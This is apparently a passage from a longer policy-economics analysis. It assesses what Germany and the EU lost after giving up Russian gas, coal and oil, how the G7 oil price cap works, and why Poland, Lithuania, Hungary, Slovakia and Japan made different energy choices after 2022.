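In *The Green Transformation and the Costs of Market Fundamentalism*, Krebs and Weber (2025) used later data to revise the first figure to 4.1 per cent.

The institutes had expected a strong recovery from the pandemic, so stagnation was a loss even if GDP never fell much. Moll and colleagues accept that actual GDP can't be compared directly with such a forecast. They use the forecast mainly to rule out the most alarming predictions. If the cut-off had reduced GDP by 12 per cent, GDP would have had to grow by about 12 per cent without it.

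Krebs's baseline suits the question of what the whole crisis cost, but it is less suitable for judging the "What if" forecast, which compared a Germany without Russian gas to one that still received it during the war. Krebs concluded that supply-chain problems, Chinese lockdowns and sick leave could not explain the gap from his baseline. But his estimate of the loss is larger partly because it includes every effect of the war on the economy, such as uncertainty, price rises before the cut-off and the central bank's response.

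The 4.3 per cent is also the gap at the end of the year, after widening for several quarters, so the loss over the whole year was smaller. Krebs puts the cost at about €100 billion, or roughly 2.5 per cent of annual GDP, which is within the 1 to 3 per cent that "What if" predicted.

Krebs and Weber nevertheless believe that the crisis refuted the "What if" model. They read the model as implying that output would fall by no more than 1.3 per cent even if gas reached €500 per megawatt-hour, whereas in 2022 gas averaged €130 and output fell about 4 per cent short. They attribute the entire shortfall to gas prices, but Reif and colleagues found that unexpected changes in gas supply explained only a small part of the fluctuations in industrial production. However, Moll and colleagues now say that the biggest gap in their original analysis was probably that it neglected demand. When people pay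 more for energy, they buy less of everything else, which reduces other workers' incomes.

The two sides also count substitution differently. Moll and colleagues treat a firm that stops making ammonia and imports it instead as having found a substitute, while Krebs counts this as lost production. Krebs cites the research institutes' finding that about two-thirds of industry's gas savings came from producing less, and only a third from switching fuels or using gas more efficiently. Both descriptions are accurate, but Moll and colleagues' matters more for national output and Krebs's matters more for the people who worked in the ammonia plant.

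Krebs's strongest evidence is about wages. Consumer prices rose by 6.9 per cent in 2022 and wages by only about 3 per cent, so real wages fell by 4 per cent. This was the largest fall since records began in 1950, and about twice the next largest, in 1981. GDP doesn't capture this loss well because it measures what a country produces, and Germany was paying foreigners far more for its energy. The cost of net energy imports rose from €70 billion to €137 billion, an increase worth about 2 per cent of national income. Ministers had feared mass job losses, but unemployment hardly changed, and most workers lost purchasing power instead.

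Gas was not the only reason real wages fell. Krebs and Weber note that profits accounted for a larger share of inflation than usual in 2021 and 2022, so some of what workers lost stayed in Germany as profits. Real wages were flat in 2023 and grew by about 3 per cent in 2024, but were still around 8 per cent below their pre-crisis trend. GDP was about 9 per cent below its trend. Both trends start in 2010, so these later gaps include the effects of the pandemic and everything else that has held back the German economy since.

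### Industry since 2022

German industry had not recovered by March 2026, when energy-intensive production was 15.2 per cent lower than in February 2022 and industrial production as a whole was 9.5 per cent lower, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*. Makers of glass, ceramics and stone products cut output by a quarter. Oil refining grew by almost as much, so the average understates the fall across the other energy-intensive industries. Energy-intensive firms employed about 53,200 fewer people than before the invasion, a fall of 6.3 per cent, according to Chemical Processing's *German energy intensive sectors face job losses amid rising costs* (2026).

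These figures also help to separate energy from other causes. If the energy-intensive branches still make up about 16 per cent of industry, the other branches, which had barely declined in 2022, must have shrunk by around 8 per cent. Whatever has hurt them since then probably hurt the energy-intensive branches too, which leaves a difference of about 7 points that energy costs could explain. Across all of industry, that difference amounts to only about 1 point of the 9.5 per cent decline. The true share is probably higher, because expensive gas also raised electricity bills for every other firm.

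Even chemical companies have problems other than energy. Their output in 2025 was about 21 per cent below its 2021 level, and an explanation reported by Argus Media lists global overcapacity and complicated bureaucracy alongside energy costs. Industrial production fell by 1.1 per cent from June to July 2026, which Destatis' *Production in July 2026* (2026) attributes mainly to a 9.2 per cent drop in the car industry. Krebs and Weber also blame the government, which they say tightened its budget too early, in 2023.

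The most direct lasting cost of losing Russian gas is the higher price of its replacement. European gas averaged €35 per megawatt-hour in 2024, compared with around €20 before 2021. At Germany's 2022 level of consumption, the extra €15 comes to almost €12 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. The increase is modest for the country as a whole but serious for a fertilizer plant competing with American producers, whose gas prices rose much less. A new energy shock in 2026 has made the most recent figures harder to interpret.

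### Who paid

The German government took on part of the cost. In autumn 2022 it announced a relief fund of up to €200 billion, borrowed under an emergency exemption from the constitutional limit on deficits. One of the fund's main measures was the "gas price brake", which took full effect in January 2023. Moll and colleagues illustrate the brake with a household that normally uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year and sees the price rise from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

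1. Without help, its annual bill rises from €500 to €2,500.
2. The state pays the difference between the market price and 12 cents on 80 per cent of the household's past use. That is 8,000 × €0.13, or €1,040.
3. The household's bill falls to €1,460.
4. If it cuts its use to 7,000 kilowatt-hours, it still receives €1,040 and pays only €710.

Because the payment depended on past use, the household still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it did not use. Under a simple price cap of 12 cents, it would have saved only 12. Germany could therefore protect people's incomes without encouraging them to burn more gas.

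The state also rescued Uniper, Germany's largest importer of Russian gas. Uniper had promised to supply its customers at agreed prices, so when Gazprom stopped delivering, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at several times the cost. The government planned to recover importers' losses through a levy on gas customers, but dropped the levy just before it was due to start. It took over about 99 per cent of Uniper at the end of 2022 and put in roughly €13.5 billion of capital. Across the EU, governments set aside more than €500 billion to shield households and firms from high energy prices.

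In 2022 and 2023, Germany spent only about €70 billion of the €200 billion it had announced, according to Krebs and Weber. They estimate its energy relief at 1 per cent of GDP in each of those years, half the annual rate of its pandemic programmes. Although the amount spent is the better measure of what relief cost, the €200 billion is better evidence of resolve, since it shows how much the government was prepared to borrow before it knew that prices would fall. But the borrowing was meant to help Germany withstand a cut-off, so it doesn't show that Germany would have chosen to give up Russian gas.

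People outside Europe bore some of the burden. From July 2022 to March 2023, Europe outbid other buyers to import 470 TWh more LNG than usual. Asian LNG imports fell from 1,640 to 1,330 TWh in 2022, though Moll and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the effect of the price from that of Asia's slow recovery from the pandemic. Either way, Germany's losses would have been larger if Asian buyers had needed the gas more or had been able to pay as much for it.

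Relief also makes it harder to measure how much cost the public would tolerate. The household in the example sees its bill rise by €960, although its gas costs €2,000 more. The government borrows the other €1,040, which taxpayers repay over many years. If the household doesn't protest, it has shown that it will accept an extra €960 on its bill, but not whether it would have accepted the full €2,000. The borrowing is evidence of what ministers, rather than the public, were willing to pay. Adding relief spending to the loss of GDP or real wages would count some losses twice, because much of the relief compensated people for those losses.

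Even the protected public may have been less tolerant than it looked. Krebs and Weber point out that support for the far-right AfD doubled during the crisis, and argue that relief came too late to prevent this. The timing fits their argument, but voters had other grievances in those years, including immigration, so it's hard to say how much of the rise was due to energy. In the 2025 election the AfD won more votes than Scholz's Social Democrats.

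## The European bans on Russian coal and oil

The EU chose to ban Russian coal and most Russian oil in 2022, though it had not chosen to lose Russian gas. All 27 member states agreed to both bans, so the bans are the clearest evidence of the losses European governments were willing to accept that year.

### The coal ban

On 8 April 2022, six weeks into the war, the EU banned imports of all Russian coal as part of its fifth package of sanctions. Companies could not sign new contracts from that day and had until the second week of August to end their existing ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that Russia would lose €8 billion a year. That was twice the figure Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had given three days earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU adopts new sanctions against Russia including coal import ban* (2022).

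The EU was buying about 50 million tonnes of Russian coal a year. S&P Global's *EU agrees to adopt fifth sanctions package* (2022) reported that the head of Euracoal, the European coal industry's association, thought replacing it would be "difficult, but not impossible" because so many countries sell coal. Euracoal suggested that half could come from the United States and a quarter from Australia.

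Coal delivered to north-west European ports then cost about $290 a tonne, about $155 more than in January. If the ban had caused that entire rise, the EU would have paid an extra $7.8 billion a year for 50 million tonnes, or about €16 per inhabitant. This is only a rough guide to the expected cost, because the ban could have pushed prices higher, but much of the rise came before anyone had proposed it.

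Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that the EU adopted the package because of the atrocities in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops had killed civilians. Europeans learned more from Bucha about how Russia was fighting than about any danger to themselves, so the coal ban looks more like punishment than self-protection. In the rule set out earlier, Bucha raised R, the benefit of acting whether or not the sanction protects the stake. The ban cost €16 per person, so R alone might have justified it. If so, the ban is weak evidence of how much Europe valued the stake.

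### The oil ban and its exemptions

The oil ban was a larger sacrifice than the coal ban and took longer to agree on. The Commission proposed it on 4 May, EU leaders settled on a weaker version on 30 May, and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, adopted that version on 3 June as part of the sixth sanctions package.

| Import | Ban adopted | Full effect | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
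| Coal | April 2022 | August 2022 | None |
| Crude oil by sea | June 2022 | 5 December 2022 | Bulgaria, until the end of 2024 |
| Refined products, such as diesel | June 2022 | 5 February 2023 | Bulgaria, until the end of 2024; one product for Croatia, until the end of 2023 |
| Crude oil by pipeline | Exempt | No date | |
| Fuel refined elsewhere from Russian crude | July 2025 | January 2026 | |

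The Druzhba pipeline carries Russian crude to central Europe. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/879* (2022) exempts this oil from the ban until the Council decides otherwise. The countries concerned must look for other supplies but have no deadline. The regulation also limits how far they can profit from the exemption. They may not resell the crude, and since February 2023 they have not been allowed to sell fuel made from it to other countries, although Czechia could keep buying such fuel for another ten months. If the pipeline stops for reasons outside a landlocked country's control, that country may import Russian crude by sea instead. The Commission later confirmed that Hungary could do this after Russian attacks put the pipeline out of action, according to Babel's *The European Commission said that Hungary can import Russian oil*.

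Germany and Poland also received oil through the Druzhba, and the exemption would have let them continue. Both promised to stop by the end of the year anyway. These promises raised the share of Russian oil imports that the EU would give up from about 75 to 90 per cent, according to S&P Global's *EU agrees compromise deal to ban 90% of Russian oil imports* (2022). Germany's promise is better evidence of its resolve than its vote for the ban, because the ban did not require it to give up this oil. But Germany has ports, so it could replace pipeline oil more easily than the landlocked countries.

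S&P Global estimated that the EU would lose about 2.1 million barrels of crude a day within six months and 1.2 million barrels of refined products by the end of the year. Diesel was the biggest problem, since Russia had supplied 60 per cent of Europe's diesel imports. The long phase-in reduced the expected cost by giving refiners time to find other suppliers, but it also gave Russia time to find other customers. India and China were already buying more Russian crude at a discount.

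### How the price cap works

The sixth package also prohibited EU companies from insuring or financing shipments of Russian oil to the rest of the world from December. This could have hurt Russia more than the import ban, because most of its oil trade depended on Western services. Britain, for example, writes about 60 per cent of the world's liability insurance for ships. Russia was exporting about 8 million barrels a day, and many analysts expected that it would be unable to ship 1 to 2 million of them. Wolfram, Johnson and Rachel (2022) calculated in *The Price Cap on Russian Oil Exports, Explained* that losing 2 million barrels a day could raise the world price by at least $20 a barrel.

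The US Treasury therefore proposed to relax the services ban. Under the price cap, which the G7 countries and their allies introduced in December 2022, Western firms may still provide services for Russian oil if it is sold at or below the cap.

1. A buyer of Russian crude, such as an Indian refinery, usually needs a tanker, insurance and finance from coalition countries.
2. Firms in those countries may provide them only if the buyer pays no more than the cap, which was initially $60 a barrel.
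3. The refinery can sell its fuel at world prices, so it gains from paying less for crude.
4. Russia can extract oil from some established fields for perhaps less than $10 a barrel, so it still earns more by selling at $60 than by leaving the oil in the ground.
5. Buyers who use no Western services may pay any price. But they can bargain for a discount as long as Russia would otherwise have to sell some of its oil at the cap.

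The Atlantic Council noted that the EU was sceptical of this idea in June but had adopted it by October. In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary for Economic Policy Ben Harris*, Harris (2023) stressed that the Treasury did not want to stop the trade in Russian oil: "Just the opposite, we want to ensure it stays on the market."

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that Russia exports 8 million barrels a day at $80 each, roughly the situation before the cap.

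| Policy | Russian exports per day | Price Russia receives | Russian revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 8 million barrels | $80 | $640 million |
| Full services ban | 6 million barrels | $100 | $600 million |
| Cap of $60 that everyone obeys | 8 million barrels | $60 | $480 million |

The services ban would cost Russia 6 per cent of its revenue and make oil a quarter more expensive for everyone else. A price cap that everyone obeyed would cost Russia 25 per cent without raising the world price. Wanting to keep Russian oil flowing therefore does not by itself show weak resolve, because even a coalition willing to pay a great deal would prefer the cap if it could enforce it.

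The level of the cap is more revealing, because it appears to have been well above the price of Russian crude. In March 2023 Harris said that Russian oil sold for about $30 less than Brent, the global benchmark, and that $150 was more than twice the current price. Those figures put Brent below $75 and Russian crude below about $45. Harris also cited an estimate that 75 per cent of Russia's seaborne trade used no Western services.

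The coalition could have set a lower cap, but this would have risked raising the world oil price. Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram later modelled the choice, and two of them discussed it in the American Economic Association's *The economics of sanctioning a petrostate* (2026). If nobody can evade the cap, governments should set it as close as possible to Russia's cost of production. If Russia can sell some oil outside the cap, a lower cap gives it more reason to withhold the rest and drive up the price. Rachel suggested that a government "terrified of a price spike" might choose about $55, which is below the $60 the coalition chose, and that a more hawkish one would go lower.

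This suggests that the coalition was willing to give up its own purchases of Russian oil but unwilling to take much risk of a higher world price. Some of its caution was on behalf of others. The U.S. Department of the Treasury emphasized poorer importing countries, which had not chosen the sanctions but would have suffered from a price spike. Inflation was also already high, and a further rise in fuel prices might have weakened public support for the sanctions. These were sensible reasons for caution, but the caution still implies a limit to the economic harm the coalition would accept.

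### Bargaining under unanimity

In *Slowly but surely?*, Francesca Batzella (2024) traces the negotiations over energy in the EU's first ten sanctions packages. She describes the results as late and limited, with many exemptions for oil and no measures on gas or nuclear fuel. She argues that this was because member states wanted different things, depending on the type of fuel, how much they relied on Russia, their geography and their commercial interests.

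The oil negotiations fit this account well. Fortune reported that Hungary received 65 per cent of its oil through the Druzhba pipeline and, like Slovakia and Czechia, has no coast. Bulgaria was exempted even though it has a port. Its government argued that the refinery at Burgas needed time to adapt to other crude. According to Serbia Energy, Croatia's refinery at Rijeka did not depend directly on Russian crude, but Croatia sought permission to import Russian vacuum gas oil, a partly refined product that made diesel production faster and easier. Coal divided governments less. Russia supplied 54 per cent of the EU's hard coal imports in 2020, but Energy Monitor called this "a large percentage of a small number" because the EU had been phasing out coal for decades.

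Batzella's factors better explain why governments wanted different exemptions than why they all accepted a ban. A review of the research, *The EU's Approach to Sanctions on Russia*, finds several other explanations for EU sanctions, including shared norms, emotional reactions to the war and the sense of threat that comes from living close to Ukraine.

These differences mattered because EU sanctions require unanimity under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union. A single government can block a whole package, so the others have reason to grant it any exemption they prefer to losing the package. In May 2022 S&P Global expected about 200,000 barrels a day to keep flowing to Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia. By allowing this, the other governments could secure a ban on ten times as much crude. Hungary had also asked for money to convert its refineries and expand a pipeline from Croatia, work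 that its foreign minister claimed could cost up to $800 million. It held out for almost four weeks before accepting the compromise.

A unanimous package is therefore poor evidence of how resolved the average member is. It shows what the least willing government would accept once it had its exemption, and more willing governments might have accepted much larger losses. They had another option, because tariffs under the EU's trade powers require only a qualified majority. *The Costs of War*, a paper from the Swedish research institute SIEPS, proposed such tariffs on Russian oil and gas, but the EU did not adopt them in 2022.

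Governments still use their vetoes in this way. By 2026 the EU had lowered its cap on the price of Russian oil to $44 and made it move automatically with market prices. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices rose, the Commission proposed freezing the cap so that Russia would not benefit, as Verhelst (2026) reported in *EU proposes freezing Russian oil price cap*. The cap could have jumped if governments had not agreed in time, which strengthened any government prepared to hold out. Governments agreed on 23 July, after Greece won an exemption for shipping Russian LNG from the Arctic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions*. The EU also dropped a proposed ban on Russian cod and pollock that Portugal and France had opposed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *EU låser oljepristaket i ny sanksjonspakke mot Russland*.

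### Why the EU banned oil but not gas

Because coal and oil travel by ship, a European ban mainly changes who buys from whom. If Europe stops buying Russian crude, Russia can sell it to India, and the Middle Eastern producers that used to supply India can sell more to Europe. The world supply stays about the same, and the main drawbacks are longer voyages and some adjustment at refineries. Most of Russia's gas for Europe, however, came through pipelines that led nowhere else. If Europe had refused this gas, most of it would have been lost to the world market, and Europeans would have had to use less.

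The expected cost of the oil ban is hard to estimate. The EU uses roughly 10 million barrels of oil a day, so a $20 increase in the world price would have cost it about €68 billion a year. Oil traders apparently expected a smaller increase, since Brent rose by only 2 per cent, or about $2.40, after the leaders' deal. An increase of that size would cost the EU about €8 billion a year. But the Commission had announced its plan weeks earlier, so the price may already have reflected much of the ban's effect.

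Germany uses about 2 million barrels of oil a day, so a price increase of $20 a barrel would have cost it almost €14 billion a year. It accepted that risk but refused a gas embargo. If the embargo would have improved the odds of protecting Ukraine by 10 percentage points, then on Schularick's estimate of its cost, the refusal implies that Germany valued protecting Ukraine at no more than €1.2 trillion. If the oil ban would have improved the odds as much, Germany's acceptance of it implies a value of at least about €140 billion, or at least about €16 billion if Germany expected oil to rise by only $2.40.

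The two measures would probably not have been equally effective. Oil and refined products earned Russia $189 billion in 2019 and gas only $51 billion, so Russia had more to lose from an effective oil embargo. But Russia could find other customers on the world market, just as Europe could find other suppliers. The import ban still cost Russia some money, because it had to ship its crude further and accept a discount, as Kilian, Rapson and Schipper argue in *Response to "Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil"*. If the oil ban improved the odds by only 2 percentage points, a €14 billion cost implies that Germany had at least €700 billion at stake, unless it had other reasons to act.

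### The bans and the cap in 2026

The EU no longer imports Russian coal, and Russia's share of its oil imports fell from about 26 per cent in 2021 to 2 per cent in 2025, according to ECFR's *Electric collective*. The temporary exemption has lasted more than four years, and the Commission is preparing rules to end the remaining crude imports by the end of 2027. In December 2026 Hungary had a date for ending Russian gas imports but not oil imports, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hungary plans to end Russian gas imports by November 2027* (2026). Hungary's oil company, MOL, was asking for EU money to help it stop using Russian oil, according to Euronews's *Hungary's MOL seeks EU funding as CEO warns of costs* (2026).

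Until January 2026, European companies could also legally buy diesel that refineries in India or Turkey had made from Russian crude. Importers must now be able to show customs officials where the crude came from (*Import Ban on Refined Products Obtained from Russian Crude Oil*, 2026). EU ports still received twelve cargoes from refineries that process Russian crude in October 2026, up from seven in September (Wickenden, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, 2026). Some may have been legal, since such refineries often process other crude too.

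The price cap has become much less effective because Russia has built a "shadow fleet" of tankers that use no Western services. In October 2026 sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil. But tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries still carried 37 per cent, so the coalition retains some leverage. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30 would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter that month.

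## How Poland, Lithuania, Hungary, Slovakia and Japan chose

Governments' choices about Russian gas are better evidence of their resolve than the unanimous coal and oil bans, because each government could decide for itself whether to keep buying the gas until the EU outlawed it in January 2026. If feeling threatened makes governments accept losses, those that feared Russia most should have given up the most. The table compares four EU members with Japan, which joined the Western sanctions but set its own energy rules.

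| Country | Reliance on Russian gas before the war | Main alternatives | Government's view of Russia | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Total until 2014, partial afterwards | Its own LNG terminal | An aggressor that uses energy for blackmail | Stopped buying in April 2022 |
| Poland | About half of demand | LNG terminal, links to neighbours, Norwegian pipeline due in October 2022 | A long-standing threat | Refused to pay in roubles and lost its supply in April 2022 |
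| Hungary | Most of its gas | Pipelines from neighbours with ports | A partner, until the change of government in 2026 | Kept buying, and now plans to stop in 2027 |
| Slovakia | Most of its gas | Pipelines from neighbours with ports | An aggressor in 2022, a stable partner since 2023 | Kept buying |
| Japan | About 9 per cent of its LNG | LNG from elsewhere, at high prices | An aggressor whose example might spread to Asia | Joined the sanctions but kept the LNG |

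The four European countries fit the prediction fairly well. But Poland and Lithuania, which feared Russia most, also had the best alternatives to Russian energy, so the same pattern could appear if governments cared only about cost.

### Lithuania and Poland

Lithuania stopped importing Russian gas at the start of April 2022, apparently before any other EU country that used it. In the Ministry of Energy's *Lithuania completely abandons Russian gas imports* (2022), the energy minister, Dainius Kreivys, credited years of consistent policy and "timely infrastructure decisions". The most important was the decision to open an LNG terminal at Klaipėda in 2014. By 2022 three large cargoes a month were enough for every customer in the country. President Gitanas Nausėda wrote that past decisions allowed Lithuania to break its energy ties with Russia "with no pain", according to ClickOrlando's *Lithuania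 cuts off Russian gas imports, urges EU to do same* (2022).

If Nausėda was right, the decision is weak evidence of resolve. Lithuania's purchases were also too small to affect the war much, so q was close to zero. The benefits it expected must therefore have been mostly R, the benefits that do not depend on protecting the stake. Its energy ministry wanted to escape Russian "energy blackmail". In May, when Lithuania also gave up Russian oil and electricity, Kreivys called this an expression of solidarity with Ukraine (Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, *No more Russian oil, gas and electricity imports in Lithuania from Sunday*, 2022).

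Poland took a bigger risk. It bought 9.9 billion cubic metres (bcm) of Russian gas in 2021, according to S&P Global, and BiznesAlert put its total demand at 20 bcm. Putin's rouble decree required buyers to open accounts at Gazprombank and pay in foreign currency, which would then be converted into roubles, according to OSW's *Russia halts gas supplies to Poland and Bulgaria* (2022). PGNiG, the Polish gas company, refused, and Gazprom stopped its deliveries on 27 April. On 26 April, the day Gazprom announced the stop, Poland imposed sanctions on 50 Russian companies and oligarchs, including Gazprom, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia to stop gas supplies to Poland*.

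Russia cut off Poland's gas, but Poland could have kept it by giving way, so its refusal is evidence of resolve. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Poland was likely to lose by refusing. PGNiG's contract was due to expire at the end of 2022, and officials had repeatedly said they would not extend it. The refusal therefore put only about eight months of deliveries at risk, or about 7 bcm at the contract's rate of 10.2 bcm a year.

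Poland had also prepared for the contract to end. The table adds up BiznesAlert's figures for Poland's main sources of non-Russian gas, in bcm a year.

| Source | May 2022 | October 2022 | Once the Baltic Pipe is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| LNG terminal at Świnoujście | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Pipeline from Lithuania | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Baltic Pipe from Norway | 0 | 3 | 10 |
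| Total | 12.1 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

These sources could not meet demand of 20 bcm until the Baltic Pipe was running at full capacity, so Poland had to cover a gap for several months. People use less gas in summer, which helped somewhat. Poland's storage was also more than 75 per cent full, one of the highest levels in the EU, according to Notes from Poland's *Russia halts gas supplies to Poland after Warsaw refuses to pay* (2022).

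Poland's neighbours could supply the rest. Argus Media's *Poland reorientates gas imports after cutoff* (2022) reported that Polish gas imports from Germany almost doubled on the first day of the cut-off. Poland could refuse Russia's terms more easily because Germany was still buying Russian gas. If every European buyer had lost its Russian gas that week, Poland would have had to compete with all of them for the replacement. Mikulska and Pronińska (2022), in *Poland and Bulgaria Gas Cutoff*, cautioned at the time that the circumstances of the Polish and Bulgarian cut-offs might not apply to Gazprom's other customers.

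### How earlier fear lowered the cost

Poland and Lithuania had these alternatives largely because they had feared Russia for years. A government that expects trouble with a supplier has reason to pay for a second one in advance, and having the second makes a later break with the first much cheaper. An example with invented numbers shows how this complicates the comparison.

1. Suppose that losing Russian gas would cost a country €5 billion if it had no LNG terminal and €1 billion if it had one. The terminal costs €1 billion.
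2. The terminal saves €4 billion if the gas stops. It is therefore worth building if the government thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance of this.
3. One government puts the chance at 40 per cent and builds the terminal. Its neighbour puts it at 10 per cent and does not.
4. Ten years later Russia starts a war, and both governments become equally alarmed. Each now thinks that giving up Russian gas would be worth €3 billion.
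5. The country with the terminal gives up the gas, which costs it €1 billion. The other keeps buying, because stopping would cost it €5 billion.

Both governments felt the same threat and would have paid the same amount to respond to it. Their choices differed because of what they had feared ten years earlier. An observer who looked only at the war would wrongly conclude that the first government was more resolute, and would also underestimate what it paid, because it had already spent €1 billion on the terminal.

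The real projects were also expensive. The Baltic Pipe cost €2.1 billion, with EU support, and a Danish environmental review had halted construction for nine months, according to AKE (2022), a risk consultancy. Besides security, bargaining power was a reason to build, because a buyer with a second source of gas can negotiate a lower price from the first. Still, a government's spending to prepare for a danger is better evidence of how seriously it takes that danger than a painless decision years later.

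Historical research supports the claim that the fear came first. *The Twenty Years' Crisis of European Energy Security* traces a decades-long debate about Central and Eastern Europe's dependence on Russian gas. In *Caught in the liberal pragmatic trap?*, Godzimirski, Myhre and Onderco (2024) studied how parties in Poland, Germany and the Netherlands wrote about energy dependence in their election programmes between 2012 and 2022. They distinguish two ideal types, "liberal pragmatists", who thought that strong energy ties could make conflict with Russia less likely, and "hard core realists", who saw the same ties as a possible strategic threat. German governments largely acted as liberal pragmatists when they supported Nord Stream 2, while Polish governments acted as hard core realists when they planned to let the Gazprom contract lapse.

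Most of these programmes predate the invasion, so they show what parties expected of Russia without the hindsight that can creep into Drezner's model.

The same process can work in reverse. A government that sees little threat has less reason to build alternatives to Russian fuel, so giving up the fuel stays expensive. When the Visegrád Group countries (Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia) joined NATO and the EU, they saw Russian fuel as cheap energy rather than a geopolitical danger, according to per Concordiam's *Same Question, Different Answers*. Fidesz in Hungary and Smer in Slovakia, both sympathetic to Putin, later came to power, and energy cooperation with Russia increased.

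Even a government that fears Russia considers the economic cost of sanctions. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Polish parties and civic groups pressed for stricter sanctions, but business associations objected that Poland exported a lot of food to Russia, especially apples, and needed Russian fuel for its industry. The government then adjusted its position, according to research discussed in *The EU's Approach to Sanctions on Russia*.

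### Hungary and Slovakia

Russia cut off pipeline gas to most EU countries in 2022 but kept supplying Hungary and Slovakia, which also kept their exemption from the oil ban. Both now receive their Russian gas through TurkStream, a pipeline under the Black Sea. Their governments have argued that landlocked countries have no realistic alternative. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until 2026, also presented Russian gas as a way to keep household bills down. "We must defend our utility price cuts and caps," he wrote when announcing a legal challenge to the EU's ban on Russian gas, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán opens new front with EU over Russian gas*.

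Czechia is the best evidence against the geographical argument, because it is also landlocked and had relied on Russia for both gas and oil. *Energy Derussification of Poland's Visegrad Partners* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes how Czechia stopped using Russian gas in 2023 and Russian oil in 2025. Czechia now gets some of its gas through an LNG terminal at Eemshaven in the Netherlands, and its oil from the Italian port of Trieste through a pipeline it helped expand. Being landlocked does make the change slower, since Czechia needed three years and its own exemption to stop using Russian oil.

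Hungary had similar options. The Adria pipeline from Croatia could carry enough crude to meet the country's needs, according to PISM, which cites tests from September 2025. Slovnaft, the refinery in Bratislava, objects that the pipeline's transit fees are high and that it would be left with short-term contracts. PISM isn't neutral, since it also argues that Poland could become the region's energy hub as Russian supplies end. But the chief executive of Hungary's state-owned gas company similarly said in December 2025 that it could supply the country with enough gas even if Russian imports stopped, although prices would probably rise, according to Gas Processing News' *Hungarian energy group MVM prepares to phase out Russian gas, if needed* (2025).

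It is uncertain how much more Hungary would have paid for gas from other suppliers. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, István Kapitány, the current economy minister, says changing suppliers would add only transport costs, because Hungary's gas price already follows the main European benchmark. PISM puts Hungary's gas imports from Russia at about $200 million a month. If gas from new suppliers were 10 per cent more expensive, Hungary would pay an extra $240 million a year, or about $25 per person.

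Stopping would have cost Hungary much more in 2022, when all of Europe was looking for replacement gas. Orbán's refusal to stop buying that year is therefore weak evidence of how he valued Ukraine or feared Russia. His refusal in 2025 is stronger evidence, because stopping had become much cheaper, but it is not conclusive, because Hungary's purchases alone were too small to change the course of the war. However, Orbán also opposed an EU-wide ban, which would have cost Russia far more. In late November 2025 he went to Moscow to seek further supplies.

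Orbán's government did arrange some backup gas supplies. In September 2025 it agreed to buy 2 bcm from Shell over ten years, delivered through Germany and Czechia, according to European Pravda's *Hungary signs 10-year Shell gas deal* (2025). That is 0.2 bcm a year, less than 2 per cent of what the state gas company trades. Orbán also promised to buy $600 million of American LNG over five years, or $10 million a month, a twentieth of what Hungary was spending on imports from Russia.

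Slovakia has changed course less. Its state energy company told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Russia would cover most of the country's gas needs in 2026 (*Supplies From Russia to Cover Most of Slovakia's Natural Gas Needs*, 2026). Slovakia's contract runs until 2034, and in October 2026 a deputy speaker of its parliament said the country would look for ways to honour its agreements with Russia, according to the pro-Kremlin daily Izvestia (Фенин, *Ресурсная фаза*, 2026). In November the foreign minister, Juraj Blanár, warned that giving up Russian gas could have crushing consequences, according to Lenta.ru (*В Словакии забеспокоились из-за российского газа*, 2026).

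A long contract makes it more expensive to stop buying gas, because Gazprom could claim compensation. Slovakia's government has also used its dependence to bargain. According to PISM, the government resisted the EU's 18th and 19th sanctions packages to win support in any arbitration over its contracts and protection against higher energy prices. A government seeking such help has reason to exaggerate its costs, so Blanár's warning may overstate what Slovakia expects to lose.

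### Japan

Japan faced a milder version of the problem. In 2022 it froze Russian central bank assets, restricted exports and promised with the rest of the G7 to phase out Russian oil. Russia responded by suspending talks on a peace treaty and on the islands that both countries claim. The prime minister, Fumio Kishida, warned that "Ukraine today may be East Asia tomorrow". Yet he told parliament in March that Japan would not withdraw from Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project in Russia's far east in which the Japanese companies Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned stakes.

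The project supplied Japan with about 6 million tonnes of LNG a year, enough for roughly 3 per cent of its electricity. In spring 2022 LNG bought at short notice was much more expensive than LNG under long-term contracts. If the difference was $15 per million British thermal units, replacing the Sakhalin gas would have cost about $4.7 billion more a year, only 0.1 per cent of Japan's GDP. But the government also worried about running short, and in March it had issued its first ever warning of a power shortage in the Tokyo area.

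Leaving Sakhalin-2 might have done Russia little harm. Japanese ministers argued that another country, probably China, would take over the stakes and the gas. This was plausible, and it means q was low. Japan's decision to stay is therefore compatible with a strong wish to protect Ukraine, but it suggests that Japan valued the gesture of leaving at less than the $4.7 billion and the risk of blackouts. In mid-2022 Putin transferred the project to a new Russian company, which gave the Japanese investors a good excuse to leave, but their government encouraged them to keep their stakes.

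Kishida's warning was also mainly about China. A government that fears a precedent needs to show other potential aggressors that conquest would be punished, and Japan could do that through financial sanctions while still buying Russian gas. So Japan's fear may have been real and still have given it little reason to give up the gas.

### Separating fear from cost

Five countries are too few to measure how much threat perception matters by itself. Fear, the cost of alternatives and a ruling party's ties to Moscow could each explain much of the difference between them, and in most of these cases all three favored the same choice. A government's public statements about Russia are also an imperfect measure of its fear. Orbán had reason to play down the threat while he was buying Russian gas, and Lithuania's leaders had reason to stress it after they had stopped buying it.

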